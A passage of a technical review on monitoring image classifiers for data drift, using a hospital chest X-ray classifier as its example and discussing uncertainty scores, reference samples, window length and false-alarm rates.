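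The result for images is weak evidence about drift detection, because more than 40 retrainings barely improved the predictions. On Rialto, retraining at random or evenly spaced times worked about as well as retraining after SWAG's alarms. Winter and colleagues also had to set δ separately for each stream, from 0.1 down to 10⁻²⁰ for Rialto. Successive frames of a film are not independent, so ADWIN's guarantee against false alarms does not apply, which may be why such an extreme setting was necessary. A hospital could not tune δ this way without knowing what drift to expect.

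### Counting confident predictions

Drift can leave average uncertainty the same while changing how many predictions are very confident. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a detector for such changes. It builds on selective prediction, in which a classifier labels an image only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. The share of images it labels is its coverage.

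1. The software computes a confidence score, 1 minus the entropy, for every reference image.
2. For each of ten target coverages, such as 40%, it finds a threshold that about this share of reference images exceeds. It also computes a lower bound on the coverage, chosen so that the true coverage for undrifted images has at most a 1% chance of being lower.
3. For each window, it measures the coverage at all ten thresholds.
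4. It records how far each coverage falls short of its bound. If the bound is 40% and only 30% of the window exceeds the threshold, the shortfall is 0.10. A coverage above the bound counts as zero.
5. It averages the ten shortfalls and uses a t-test to decide whether the average is greater than zero.

After the second step, the software needs only ten thresholds and ten bounds, so the time it takes to check a window doesn't depend on the size of the reference sample. In a simulation with a million reference images, a check took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for KS tests on the classifier's 1,000 class probabilities. Most of that difference would disappear if the KS software sorted the reference values once and stored them. The hospital, with two classes and 2,000 reference images, would hardly notice the difference.

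The detector responds only to falling confidence, so a scanner that made the classifier more confident at every level would not trigger an alarm. Its p-values are also unreliable, because the t-test treats the ten values from each image as independent. By a rough calculation, an alpha of 0.05 would produce false alarms in more than a tenth of 50-image windows without drift. The hospital should instead set the alarm threshold using practice windows without drift, as DriftLens does.

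### PUDD and its need for labels

*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describes PUDD, a detector based on a "prediction uncertainty index". The index is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to an image's true class, so unlike the other measures here, it requires the correct label.

Lu and colleagues compare the index with the error rate, which also requires labels. The index can reveal a problem earlier, because the classifier may give the true class a lower probability without yet making more mistakes. PUDD counts images in several ranges of the index and puts all misclassified images in a category of their own. Suppose that the hospital has labels for 1,000 X-rays:

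| | Correct, index up to 0.1 | Correct, index above 0.1 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older 500 X-rays | 400 | 75 | 25 |
| Newer 500 X-rays | 300 | 175 | 25 |

The error rate is 5% in both rows. If nothing had changed, we would expect 350, 125 and 25 X-rays in each row. The chi-square test adds up the squared difference between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = 2 × (50²/350 + 50²/125 + 0) ≈ 54.3.

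With three categories and two rows, a value this large has a probability of about 2 in a trillion if nothing has changed. PUDD repeats the test for every way of splitting the recent data into older and newer batches. If the smallest p-value is below a threshold, it raises an alarm and discards the older data.

Lu and colleagues retrained classifiers after each alarm and measured their accuracy. When the classifiers also learned continuously between alarms, PUDD ranked first against seven older detectors in 17 of 24 combinations of non-image data and classifier. Lu and colleagues also created an image stream, CIFAR-10-CD, in which a simulated user is interested in three kinds of object and gradually changes preferences. This change in preferences is concept shift, which a test without labels could not detect. PUDD again gave the highest accuracy.

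PUDD did better with stricter thresholds, and Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of high sensitivity. Another explanation is that they did not correct for testing many divisions. Ten independent tests at a threshold of 0.1 would raise at least one false alarm 65% of the time. PUDD's tests overlap, so its false alarm rate would be lower, but a stricter threshold would still prevent many unnecessary retrainings.

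If the hospital gets diagnoses weeks later, it could use PUDD to check past performance. For immediate monitoring, it could replace the true class with the predicted one. The index would then be 1 minus the maximum softmax probability, and Lu and colleagues' proof that the index reveals every change in the error rate would no longer apply.

### Confident errors

A softmax probability measures how strongly the network favours one known class over the others, not whether the image resembles the training data. Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If a new scanner's higher contrast doubles the difference between the two logits, the odds become 81 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.988. Entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.066 nats, although the image contains no additional evidence of pneumonia.

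Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, trained classifiers without one of the classes and then mixed images of the missing class into the test data. They compared the maximum softmax probabilities for this mixed data with those for normal images, and counted a change as detected if at least half of the simulations raised an alarm. On CIFAR-10, their test detected most missing classes once these made up between 6% and 14% of the images, but it did not detect cars at any percentage when they were the missing class. They observed that classifiers often gave unfamiliar classes a wrong label with high confidence, possibly because these classifiers assigned most unfamiliar images to one "default" class.

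The more accurate classifier was also the better drift detector. On handwritten digits, a neural network with 99% accuracy detected a digit left out of its training once that digit made up about 1% of the images on average, while a simpler model with 92% accuracy needed 4%. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's confidence varies more from image to image even without drift, which makes a change harder to see. Yet the accurate network could miss changes that look obvious to people. The version trained without zeros detected zeros when they made up 1% of the images, but detected images of random pixels only at 21%.

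A test based on the model's uncertainty misses confident errors only if they are about as confident as the predictions on normal images. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when two networks trained on Titanic passenger records were given forest-fire records. Neither network made any correct predictions, but median uncertainty fell from 0.54 to 0.012 in one and from 0.57 to 0.003 in the other. A rule that flags only rising uncertainty would miss this change, while a KS test would easily detect it. The hospital's test should therefore respond to changes in both directions.

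Repeated predictions can help, but not reliably. Hoblos and colleagues' own measure, based on Monte Carlo dropout, rose from 0.026 to 2.0 on the forest-fire records. But on handwritten digits, strong noise reduced accuracy from 99% to 10% while median uncertainty rose only from 0.33 to 0.53. For pictures of clothes, median uncertainty rose to 19. The size of the increase was therefore a poor guide to how badly the network performed.

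Networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer because they have learned from the same images. Disagreement is also a better sign of drift for some types of model than for others. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports good results with small neural networks but late detection and some false alarms with decision trees. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement with the deployed model to judge whether its performance has deteriorated, which a later section discusses.

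### What a single score leaves out

Entropy does not depend on which class the classifier predicts. Suppose a classifier gives every image a probability of 0.9 for one of two classes and 0.1 for the other. It predicts class A for half the images at first and for 90% later. The entropy is 0.325 nats for every image in both periods, so no test on entropy can detect the change, however many images it uses. BBSD, which tests the class probabilities, would find a KS gap of 40 percentage points.

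Averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy would also reveal this change. The average prediction goes from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.82 and 0.18, and its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.471 nats. But the same fall could occur because class A has become more common or because the classifier has begun to favour it wrongly. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found this ambiguity when using the measure to choose a backbone for images of blood cells. High entropy of the average prediction seemed to identify the best backbone when all cell types were equally common. It failed with realistic proportions, because a good backbone should then produce an uneven average.

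In practice, classes usually differ in entropy, so label shift changes the mean entropy slightly. Suppose the average entropy is 0.4 for X-rays with pneumonia and 0.2 for the others, with an overall standard deviation of 0.2. If pneumonia rises from 2% to 6% of patients, mean entropy rises by only 0.008. To detect this in four out of five attempts, the hospital would need about 9,800 images in each of the two samples it compares, but only about 2,200 if it counted how many X-rays the classifier flags.

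Averages can also hide a change in the spread of the scores. A new scanner might make clear cases clearer and doubtful ones more doubtful. Kuang and Xia simulated such changes with artificial scores. A test of whether new scores tended to be higher or lower than old ones almost never detected the changes within 1,000 observations. A version that measured distance from the middle of the old scores nearly always did. With 50 clean images for comparison, their combination of both tests needed only 6 more images than the first test alone to detect corrupted photographs.

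### Uncertainty compared with features

The main practical advantage of uncertainty scores is that they are easy to compute. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes them as lightweight and suitable for real-time use. The hospital needs no second network or stored feature vectors, and it can monitor a commercial product that outputs only probabilities. This applies to the entropy of a single prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout with 100 repetitions, the number Winter and colleagues used, can multiply the computation per image many times over.

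Uncertainty scores also depend on the classifier's task. If a software update adds a small logo to the corner of each X-ray without changing the classifier's outputs, their entropy stays the same, though features from a general backbone may change. Monitoring entropy therefore spares the staff an unnecessary investigation.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared uncertainty scores and features on the same windows. They used classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested several changes to the images, including noise, rotation and adversarial alterations. Two changes produced opposite results. One replaced the images with ImageNet-O, whose creators chose pictures of unfamiliar objects that a ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence. The other shrank the content of each image to 90% of its size, which reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4% to 78.6%. The table gives the AUC for telling changed windows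 from unchanged ones with ResNet-50.

| Detector | All changes, 50 images | Unfamiliar objects, 50 images | Unfamiliar objects, 1,000 images | Zoom-out, 50 images | Zoom-out, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at ten thresholds | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Mean entropy | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Mean maximum probability | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| KS on class probabilities (BBSD) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
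| KS on features | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MMD on features | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

A detector using the features found unfamiliar objects in windows of 50 images, while one using the mean maximum probability was no better than guessing even with 1,000. With 1,000 images, the slight zoom-out was detectable from the outputs but not from the features. The study used only 15 random splits of the data, so a detector that guessed could easily score between 0.3 and 0.7 on a single change, and smaller differences in the last four columns mean little.

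The coverage detector and mean entropy use the same score for each image, but their results differ widely, partly because unfamiliar objects reduced the number of very confident predictions without adding many very unsure ones. The bound still held at a target coverage of 90%, and the largest shortfall was at about 40%. An ordinary KS test on entropy would also respond to such a change, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not include one, so it is unclear how much their more elaborate method adds.

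The comparison also favours the coverage detector in ways that would not apply to the hospital. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so BBSD looks for the largest of 1,000 gaps, and one of them may be large by chance. A pneumonia classifier has only two classes. MMD used only 1,000 reference images, while the other methods used 49,000. The features also came from the deployed classifier, which the chest X-ray experiments showed to be a poor choice for detecting some changes.

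Features had a slight advantage over the model's own uncertainty in a comparison on aerial photographs. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, a ResNet-18 was 98.2% accurate on its original collection and 84.4% accurate on another. The maximum softmax probability separated single images from the two collections with an AUC of 0.724. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from their usual values while allowing for normal variation, reached 0.773 but took 3.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.25 for the softmax probability.

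The study describes single-image scores as fast but only moderately accurate, and window tests on features as generally stronger. However, it did not test the single-image scores on windows. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.724 corresponds to a shift of 0.84 standard deviations. A test comparing the average score of 16 images with a large reference sample would then detect the change about 92% of the time. The same test using the Mahalanobis distance would detect it about 99% of the time. Much of the apparent weakness of uncertainty scores therefore comes from judging images one at a time.

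Neither comparison included a separate frozen backbone such as SimCLR or CLIP. With two classes, as at the hospital, entropy depends only on the pneumonia probability, and BBSD already tests the whole distribution of that probability. Entropy has an advantage mainly if scores move towards 0.5 from both sides, because both movements raise entropy and so add up to one larger difference. When only a few percent of X-rays show pneumonia, nearly all the scores are on one side and the advantage is small. A chart of mean entropy takes little work to produce and can still help staff, but the second automatic test alongside BBSD should use features from a separate backbone, which can reveal changes that don't affect the classifier's confidence.

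## How should the reference sample and the window be chosen?

A drift test responds to any difference between the reference sample and the window, whatever its cause. If the hospital's reference X-rays differ from new ones taken on the same old scanner, a valid test will raise alarms about that difference. The hospital therefore has to decide which images go into each sample before it can interpret an alarm.

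### Why the reference images should be held out

Greco and colleagues' experiment on faces suggested that a classifier's own training images make a poor reference. The pneumonia classifier was trained to separate the classes on its training X-rays, so the classes' features may be further apart there than on new X-rays. If this raises the average of one feature by 0.1 standard deviations, a test that compares averages with those of 2,000 training images at an alpha of 0.05 would raise a false alarm in 27% of windows of 200 images. With windows of 2,000 images, it would do so in 89%. BBSD and entropy have the same weakness, because classifiers tend to be more confident on images they were trained on.

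*There's Data Drift, But Does It Matter?*, an article by the monitoring software company NannyML, calls using training data as the reference one of the most common mistakes in monitoring. Roschewitz and colleagues instead drew their reference samples from the validation images and their windows from a separate test set.

The same problem arises with any processing step fitted to the reference sample. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to the open-source library Alibi Detect, therefore recommends two separate sets of old images, one for fitting steps such as PCA and one for the reference. The effect can be large. Suppose the hospital whitens all vectors with a covariance matrix of 768 normally distributed features, estimated from 1,000 reference images. The average squared distance from the centre is then about 770 for the reference images but about 3,300 for new images from the same distribution,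 a difference that any reasonable test would detect.

A backbone that has never trained on the hospital's images avoids the first problem. SimCLR trained on ImageNet has processed neither the classifier's training X-rays nor the new ones, so it has no reason to treat them differently. The hospital could then use the classifier's training images as the reference for the feature-based test, though BBSD would still need held-out images. This does not work with a backbone that someone has trained on the same X-rays, even without labels. It also fails if the developers chose the training images differently from the ones that now arrive, for instance by adding extra pneumonia cases or removing blurred images. (A later section discusses references that contain augmented images.)

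The hospital can check its choice before the new scanner arrives. *RealStats* (2026), a paper on recognizing generated images, suggests testing whether p-values on validation data follow a uniform distribution. The hospital can do this by taking many practice windows of new X-rays from the old scanner and comparing each with the reference. About 5% of the p-values should be below 0.05 and about half below 0.5. If far more are small, the reference does not represent ordinary new images, or the images are not independent.

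### When the window covers only some of the conditions

Held-out images can still produce unwanted alarms if they cover a different mix of conditions from the window. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera whose reference images span day and night. A window of only night images differs from this reference, so the test can raise an alarm every night over a change the camera's owner already expects. If half the reference images show daylight and brightness completely separates day from night, the KS gap is 50 percentage points.

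The simplest remedy is to compare night images only with night images. This becomes difficult when conditions vary continuously or in combination, as with time of day, weather and season. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer alarms, but it would also miss changes that matter.

Context-aware drift detection tests whether images taken under the same conditions still look the same. Each image needs a context value, such as the time it was taken. If the reference contains 500 day images and 500 night images, and the window contains 200 night images, the test compares the window with the night images in the reference.

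1. The software sets aside the context values of about a quarter of the window, here 50 images.
2. For each of these values, it computes a version of MMD in which images with similar contexts count most. It corrects for how many such images each sample contains, and averages the results.
3. It trains a classifier to predict, from the context alone, the probability that an image belongs to the window. For a night image this is 150/650, or about 23%, and for a day image it is zero.
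4. It reassigns every image to the reference or the window at random, using these probabilities, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of reassignments with a larger statistic than the real one.

Ordinary shuffling would put day images into the artificial windows, and the real window would stand out because it has only night images. With the probabilities from step 3, every artificial window also has only night images, so the real one stands out only if night images have changed.

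Cobb and Van Looveren tested the method on ImageNet photographs, using a pretrained SimCLR backbone. They divided the classes into six broad groups, trained a classifier to predict the group, and used its predictions as the context. They then restricted windows to images that the classifier assigned to only some of the groups. The context-aware test kept its false alarms at the intended rate, unlike a simpler method that selects reference images so that their contexts match the window's. The context-aware test also detected changes to the images within one or two groups more often than ordinary MMD did. When three or more groups changed, the two tests did about equally well.

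The method can only use contexts that occur in the reference. If the reference contains no snow, the method has nothing to compare a snowy window with. Seldon's *Context-Aware Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the documentation for the software version, adds that the context must include everything the user is willing to let change. If the camera's owner records the time but not the weather, a week of rain can still raise an alarm.

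Including too much in the context can make the test miss changes that matter, because it ignores any change that the context explains. If the hospital uses the classifier's predictions as the context, a rise in pneumonia will not raise an alarm, but a new scanner may not raise one either if its main effect is to make healthy patients' X-rays resemble earlier pneumonia cases. The hospital should therefore monitor the context itself, for example by charting the share of X-rays that the classifier flags.

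### Several images of one patient

Images of the same patient resemble each other, so 200 X-rays of 100 patients contain less information than 200 X-rays of 200 patients. If every patient has two X-rays and a feature has a correlation of 0.8 between them, the variance of its average is 1.8 times as large as with independent images. A test that assumes independence and uses an alpha of 0.05 then raises false alarms about 14% of the time. With four equally similar images per patient, the variance is 3.4 times as large and the false-alarm rate is about 29%.

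An experiment with yeast shows the size of the problem in real data. *Mutational sources of trans-regulatory variation affecting gene expression in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports measurements of one unmodified strain at 146 positions on laboratory plates, with four populations at each position. The researchers compared the four populations at one position with all the others. Since the strain was the same, about 5% of the p-values should have been below 0.05, but 25.3% were with a t-test and 13.7% with a rank-based test. Both tests assume that all the populations are independent, but populations at the same position were more alike than populations at different positions.

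A permutation test can avoid these false alarms by moving all of a patient's images together. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule for brain-imaging studies, allowing only rearrangements that preserve the dependence between observations. Groups can trade places only if they have the same size and internal structure. The hospital would therefore swap patients who have two X-rays only with each other, and do the same for patients who have one. The method also handles nested groups, such as several images per visit and several visits per patient. Restricting the rearrangements can lower the detection rate, because fewer are left to compare with.

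Roschewitz and colleagues applied this rule to mammograms, where an examination normally produces four images, two of each breast. They dropped examinations with any other number of images, kept one per patient, and sampled and permuted whole examinations. Permuting whole examinations does not help BBSD, however, because the KS formula assumes that all images are independent. This assumption may have contributed to BBSD's excess false alarms on mammograms, which Roschewitz and colleagues attribute to uneven class sizes.

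For KS, the hospital can use one image per patient, or compute D as usual and get its p-value by permuting the data with each patient's images kept together. Images of different patients can also be related, as can successive frames of a video or X-rays taken on a day when the scanner was badly adjusted. Images from the same clip or day should then be kept together.

### How long the window should be

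A longer window detects smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill. Suppose the hospital always tests the latest n images against a very large reference, and a new scanner shifts a score by δ standard deviations. Once k images from the new scanner have arrived, the window's average has moved by δ × k/n. At an alpha of 0.05, the alarm threshold is 1.96/√n, so the average shift reaches it when

k = 1.96 × √n / δ.

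For a shift of one standard deviation, this takes 20 new images with a window of 100 and 62 with a window of 1,000. The shorter window detects the shift sooner because it contains fewer old images to dilute the change. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the window of 1,000 needs 620 new images, or about 12 days at 50 X-rays a day. The window of 100 would need 196, more than it holds. Even when all its images are new, it detects the small shift in only 17% of tests, compared with 89% for the longer window.

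*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of drift detectors, describes the same trade-off and calls it difficult to set a window size in advance. The hospital could run a short and a long window side by side, but this would mean more tests and therefore more false alarms, which the next section discusses.

A larger reference sample doesn't delay detection, but its benefit soon levels off. With a window of 200 images, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.100 standard deviations if the reference also has 200 images. It falls to 0.074 with 2,000 reference images and only to 0.071 with 20,000. Once the reference is about ten times the size of the window, adding images helps mainly by covering more conditions.

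*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, the aerial-photograph study from November 2026, tested much shorter windows, of 16, 32 or 64 images from the unfamiliar collection, UCMerced. It used features from the ResNet-18 described in the previous section. It compared three open-source libraries: Alibi Detect, with KS, Cramér-von Mises, LSDD and MMD tests; NannyML, with its own KS test and the Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distances; and PyTorch-OOD, with the single-image scores discussed earlier.

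Detection rates generally rose with window size, but the methods differed widely. Cramér-von Mises detected most drifted windows even with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance detected few of the smaller ones. This may be because the Hellinger distance relies on histograms, and 16 images leave many bins almost empty. The ranking of the methods could change with the network or the collection.

The libraries also differed in speed. Alibi Detect's KS test ran faster than NannyML's, although both use the same statistic. MMD and LSDD were faster than the other window tests because they ran on a graphics processor.

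The measured times exclude feature extraction and the wait for the window to fill. A drone that takes one photograph per second needs 64 seconds to fill the largest window, and a hospital with 50 X-rays a day needs more than a day. The difference in speed between two libraries would not matter to the hospital. Even a window of 16 takes the drone 16 seconds to fill, which is too long if it has to react within milliseconds.

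The detection rates cover only windows from the new collection. A detector that raised an alarm on every window would score 100%, so we cannot tell from the study whether the Cramér-von Mises test was sensitive or raised too many alarms. The two collections also differ in location, camera and image processing. A test that separates them with 16 images might need far more images to detect a change in only one of these.

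### How the window affects what counts as drift

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that the drift a detector measures depends on how the data is divided as well as on what has changed. In their example, the average of a measurement rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that splits this period in the middle compares an average of about 2.5 with one of about 7.5. The difference is 5, although the first and last moments differ by 10. Moving the split does not change this difference. If the split comes after 10 steps, the averages are about 0.5 and 5.5, so the older part represents the start better but the newer part represents the end less well.

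With a fixed reference sample, the hospital does not need to find where to divide its history, because it wants to know whether current images differ from those on which the classifier was validated. It still has to choose the length of the window, which affects what counts as normal variation. Suppose pneumonia rises every winter and the reference covers a whole year. Weekly windows may then raise alarms in both winter and summer, while year-long windows never respond to the seasons. Both results are correct, because the two tests compare different periods with the reference. If the hospital wants to ignore the seasons but detect a new scanner within a week, it can use the month as a context.

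Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and call drift detection ill-posed, partly because in practice nobody can usually verify whether an alarm was right. They compared models with and without drift detectors on 11 data streams. On Rialto, the time-lapse film from the previous section, a random forest retrained every 50 images on recent data was 80.3% accurate. An adaptive forest with built-in drift detection reached 72.8%, and a forest that was never retrained reached 14.2%. On electricity-market data, the adaptive forest did better, with 88.3% against 81.9% for the regularly retrained one.

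These results are a reason to doubt that detectors are the best way to schedule retraining when correct labels arrive quickly. They matter less to a hospital that gets its labels late and needs to know whether to trust the classifier in the meantime. The hospital would still find it hard to verify alarms. It can partly overcome this by simulating known changes, but it can't be certain that a real change will resemble them.

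### When to update the reference

Slow drift can enter a rolling reference, just as it can enter LargeMonitor's buffer of recent images. Alibi Detect offers a rolling reference as an option, made up of the last N images the detector has processed. Suppose a scanner's detector plate ages and each week's images are 0.02 standard deviations brighter than the last. With 200 images a week, a test that compares each week with the previous one raises an alarm 5.5% of the time, barely above the 5% expected without drift. After a year, the images are about one standard deviation brighter. A test against 200 images from the first week would detect the change about half the time after ten weeks and 98% of the time after twenty.

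A fixed reference eventually becomes outdated too. After the hospital replaces its scanner, comparing new images with those from the old one will keep producing alarms about a known change. The hospital then needs a new reference, but it should adopt one only after confirming on labelled images from the new scanner that the classifier still works.

Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested MMC+, a system that works this way, on chest X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital. Their fixed reference contained 14,936 images from October to December 2019, the three months after the period that supplied the classifier's training images. The window covered 30 days, or roughly 4,300 images, and moved forward one day at a time.

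MMC+ combines the appearance of the images, the classifier's outputs, and metadata such as the scanner model and the patient's age. For appearance, it uses feature vectors of 1,024 numbers from MedImageInsight, a medical foundation model (a large network trained for many uses). An earlier version used a network that each hospital would have had to train on its own images.

1. The software draws two random subsets, U and V, from the reference, each as large as the window. The reference must therefore be larger than the window.
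2. It measures the distance from U to the window and subtracts the distance from U to V, which reflects chance variation alone. It does this 20 times, takes the average as its estimate, and uses the smallest and largest results as bounds.
3. It standardizes each distance using the variation among 30-day windows within the reference period.
4. It adds up the distances, giving more weight to those that correlated with the classifier's AUC during the reference period.

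The last two steps use little data, because three months contain only three non-overlapping 30-day windows. The weights also require labels for the reference images, although monitoring does not.

MMC+ stayed steady until March 2020, then rose sharply as the COVID-19 pandemic reached Massachusetts, and remained high until the data ended in mid-2021. The mix of images had changed considerably, with portable scanners producing 28% of the reference images but 51% of the later ones. The change was visible in appearance, outputs and metadata, so this test does not show whether the foundation model could detect a change that is not visible in the metadata.

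Merkow and colleagues also monitored individual departments, which is a simple way to allow for context. The emergency room's images changed much like those of the hospital as a whole. An outpatient operating room had fewer images, then a 50-day gap, and showed no lasting drift afterwards. The bounds around its estimate widened as the number of images fell, which helps staff distinguish a lack of data from a change in the images.

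To show how an update works, Merkow and colleagues replaced the reference on 1 January 2021 with images from the previous three months, and MMC+ fell back to its normal range. They describe this as restoring the model's stability, but the new reference did not change the classifier. The lower values show only that the images of early 2021 resembled those of late 2020. MMC+ would have fallen just as much if the classifier had been performing badly in both periods.

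The hospital should therefore keep the old reference after an update, so it can still measure how far the images have moved since the original validation. If it retrains the classifier on images from the new scanner, it also has to keep some of them out of training for the new reference.

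## Which significance level should be used, and how many false alarms will it produce?

Alpha limits false alarms in a single test, but the hospital will test a new window every day. If nothing changes for 30 days and the daily tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − alpha)^30.

If a hospital tests for drift once a day, the tests are independent and no drift occurs, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79% at an alpha of 0.05, 26% at 0.01 and 3% at 0.001. The hospital can expect about 18 false alarms a year at 0.05, about 4 a year at 0.01 and one every 2.7 years at 0.001.

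Tests on overlapping data produce false alarms in fewer runs than independent tests would, but the alarms come in clusters. In each of 10,000 simulated runs, Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, drew 100 random numbers with a true average of zero and ran a t-test after each number from the twentieth onwards, for a total of 81 tests. At an alpha of 0.05, 23% of runs contained a false alarm, compared with the 98% expected from 81 independent tests. The average over all runs was 4.1 false alarms, so a run with any false alarm had about 18 of them. Staff who see an alarm persist for several days may take this as confirmation, although each test mostly reuses the data from the one before.

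### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often drift occurs. Suppose 1 window in 100 has drifted, and the test detects 80% of drifted windows at an alpha of 0.05. Among 10,000 windows, it raises 80 real alarms and 495 false ones, so 14% of the alarms are real. A smaller alpha increases this share but also lowers the detection rate. The table shows both effects for a test that compares averages.

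| Alpha | Detection rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 59% | 59 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 31 | 10 | 76% |

A new scanner affects every window until someone responds, so a test with a detection rate of 31% has another chance to detect the change each day. If daily windows are independent, the average wait for an alarm is 1.3 days at an alpha of 0.05 and 3.2 days at 0.001. The stricter level therefore removes 98% of the false alarms and adds about two days to the wait. The added delay is much longer for a weaker change. If the test detects the change in 20% of windows at 0.05, it detects it in about 1.5% at 0.001, and the average wait rises from 5 days to more than two months.

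Some teams keep alpha at 0.05 and respond only to two alarms in a row. With independent windows, the probability of a false response within 30 days is about 7%, and the strong change in the table takes 2.8 days to detect on average. A single test with the same 7% risk would take about 2.5 days, so the rule has no great advantage. With overlapping windows, the rule protects much less against false responses because false alarms cluster.

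### Correcting for many features

If the hospital tests each feature separately, it also runs many tests at once. Dividing alpha by the number of features (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the probability of at least one false alarm at or below alpha, because that probability cannot exceed the sum of the individual tests' false-alarm probabilities. This holds regardless of how the features are related.

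With 512 features and an alpha of 0.05, a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is about 0.0001 or lower. With 200 images in each sample, this requires a KS gap of 22.3 percentage points, compared with 13.6 points for a single feature tested alone. The hospital would need about 540 images in each sample for a gap of 13.6 points to raise an alarm when testing all 512 features.

The correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated. Seldon warns that the real false-alarm rate can then be as low as the intended rate divided by the number of features. If all 512 features were copies of one another, the rate would be 0.0001 instead of 0.05, and the hospital would detect drift less often for no benefit.

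The smallest p-value a permutation test can produce with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so a level of 0.05/512 requires at least 10,239 shuffles. DataEval's MMD test uses 100 by default, which makes the smallest p-value 0.0099. If the hospital set alpha to 0.001 and kept that default, the test could never raise an alarm. If the software instead leaves the real split out of the count, about 1% of windows without drift would get a p-value of zero and raise an alarm, ten times the rate the hospital chose.

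Even at an alpha of 0.05, 100 shuffles are too few to estimate the p-value precisely. If a window's exact p-value is 0.05, its estimate can fall anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.09, so repeating the test on the same images can reverse the result.

MMD produces a single p-value, so it needs no such correction. For KS, the hospital can avoid the extreme significance levels by using the largest gap among all the features as its only statistic. The software repeatedly shuffles whole feature vectors between the two samples and finds the largest gap each time. Shuffling whole vectors preserves the correlations between features, and the hospital can compare the resulting p-value directly with 0.05.

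Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than Bonferroni. It aims to limit the expected share of flagged features that are false, instead of the probability of flagging any feature falsely. The usual procedure sorts the K p-values and raises an alarm if, for some i, the i-th smallest is at most i × 0.05/K. Suppose the 20 smallest of 512 p-values are all 0.0015. Bonferroni raises no alarm because none is below its limit of 0.0001, but the false discovery rate procedure does because its limit for the twentieth-smallest value is 0.00195. If only one feature has changed, the two rules are about equally sensitive.

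When nothing has drifted, every flagged feature is a false positive, so this procedure also keeps the false-alarm probability at 0.05 for independent features. It does not limit the share of alarms that are false over a month of monitoring. To do that, the hospital would have to wait until the end of the month and apply the procedure to all the daily p-values together.

A correction also can't help KS detect changes that affect only how features vary together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) tested KS with Bonferroni in simulations with 100 independent features. It raised false alarms in 5% of cases, as intended, but when only the correlations changed, it missed the drift in 91% to 99% of cases, even with 87,900 observations. MMD also missed most of these changes, but every method was limited to the same amount of computation, so MMD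 with a permutation test could use only 100 observations.

### A study of false alarms in daily monitoring

Singh (2026) counted false alarms directly in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, using census records with 14 features rather than images. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh compared a fixed reference with a batch of 50 to 500 records from the same data. Singh repeated the 30-day simulation five times for each batch size.

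The population stability index (PSI) compares histograms and is common in credit scoring. At the usual threshold of 0.2, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300 or more. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for a batch of 50. The false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold on a distance therefore depends on batch size, unlike that of a threshold on a valid p-value.

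Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced the false alarms of KS, MMD and LSDD, but the paper's tables show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction for all three tests at all ten batch sizes. Singh concludes that the correction made the tests less sensitive, but the paper's table of results on drifted data includes no corrected tests.

The false alarm counts suggest that both sets of runs may have used 0.007, the stricter level that Singh gives for the corrected tests. Over 1,500 days without drift, KS raised 11 false alarms, MMD 9 and LSDD 17. A valid test would raise about 75 at 0.05 and about 10 at 0.007. The 0.007 level is itself miscalculated, since 0.05/14 is 0.0036. MMD and LSDD also did not need a correction for the number of features.

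The study is more useful for choosing a test. When Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, KS detected the largest change on 90% of days, while MMD never detected a change. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a shift in one feature went undetected among many unchanged ones.

### CUSUM charts

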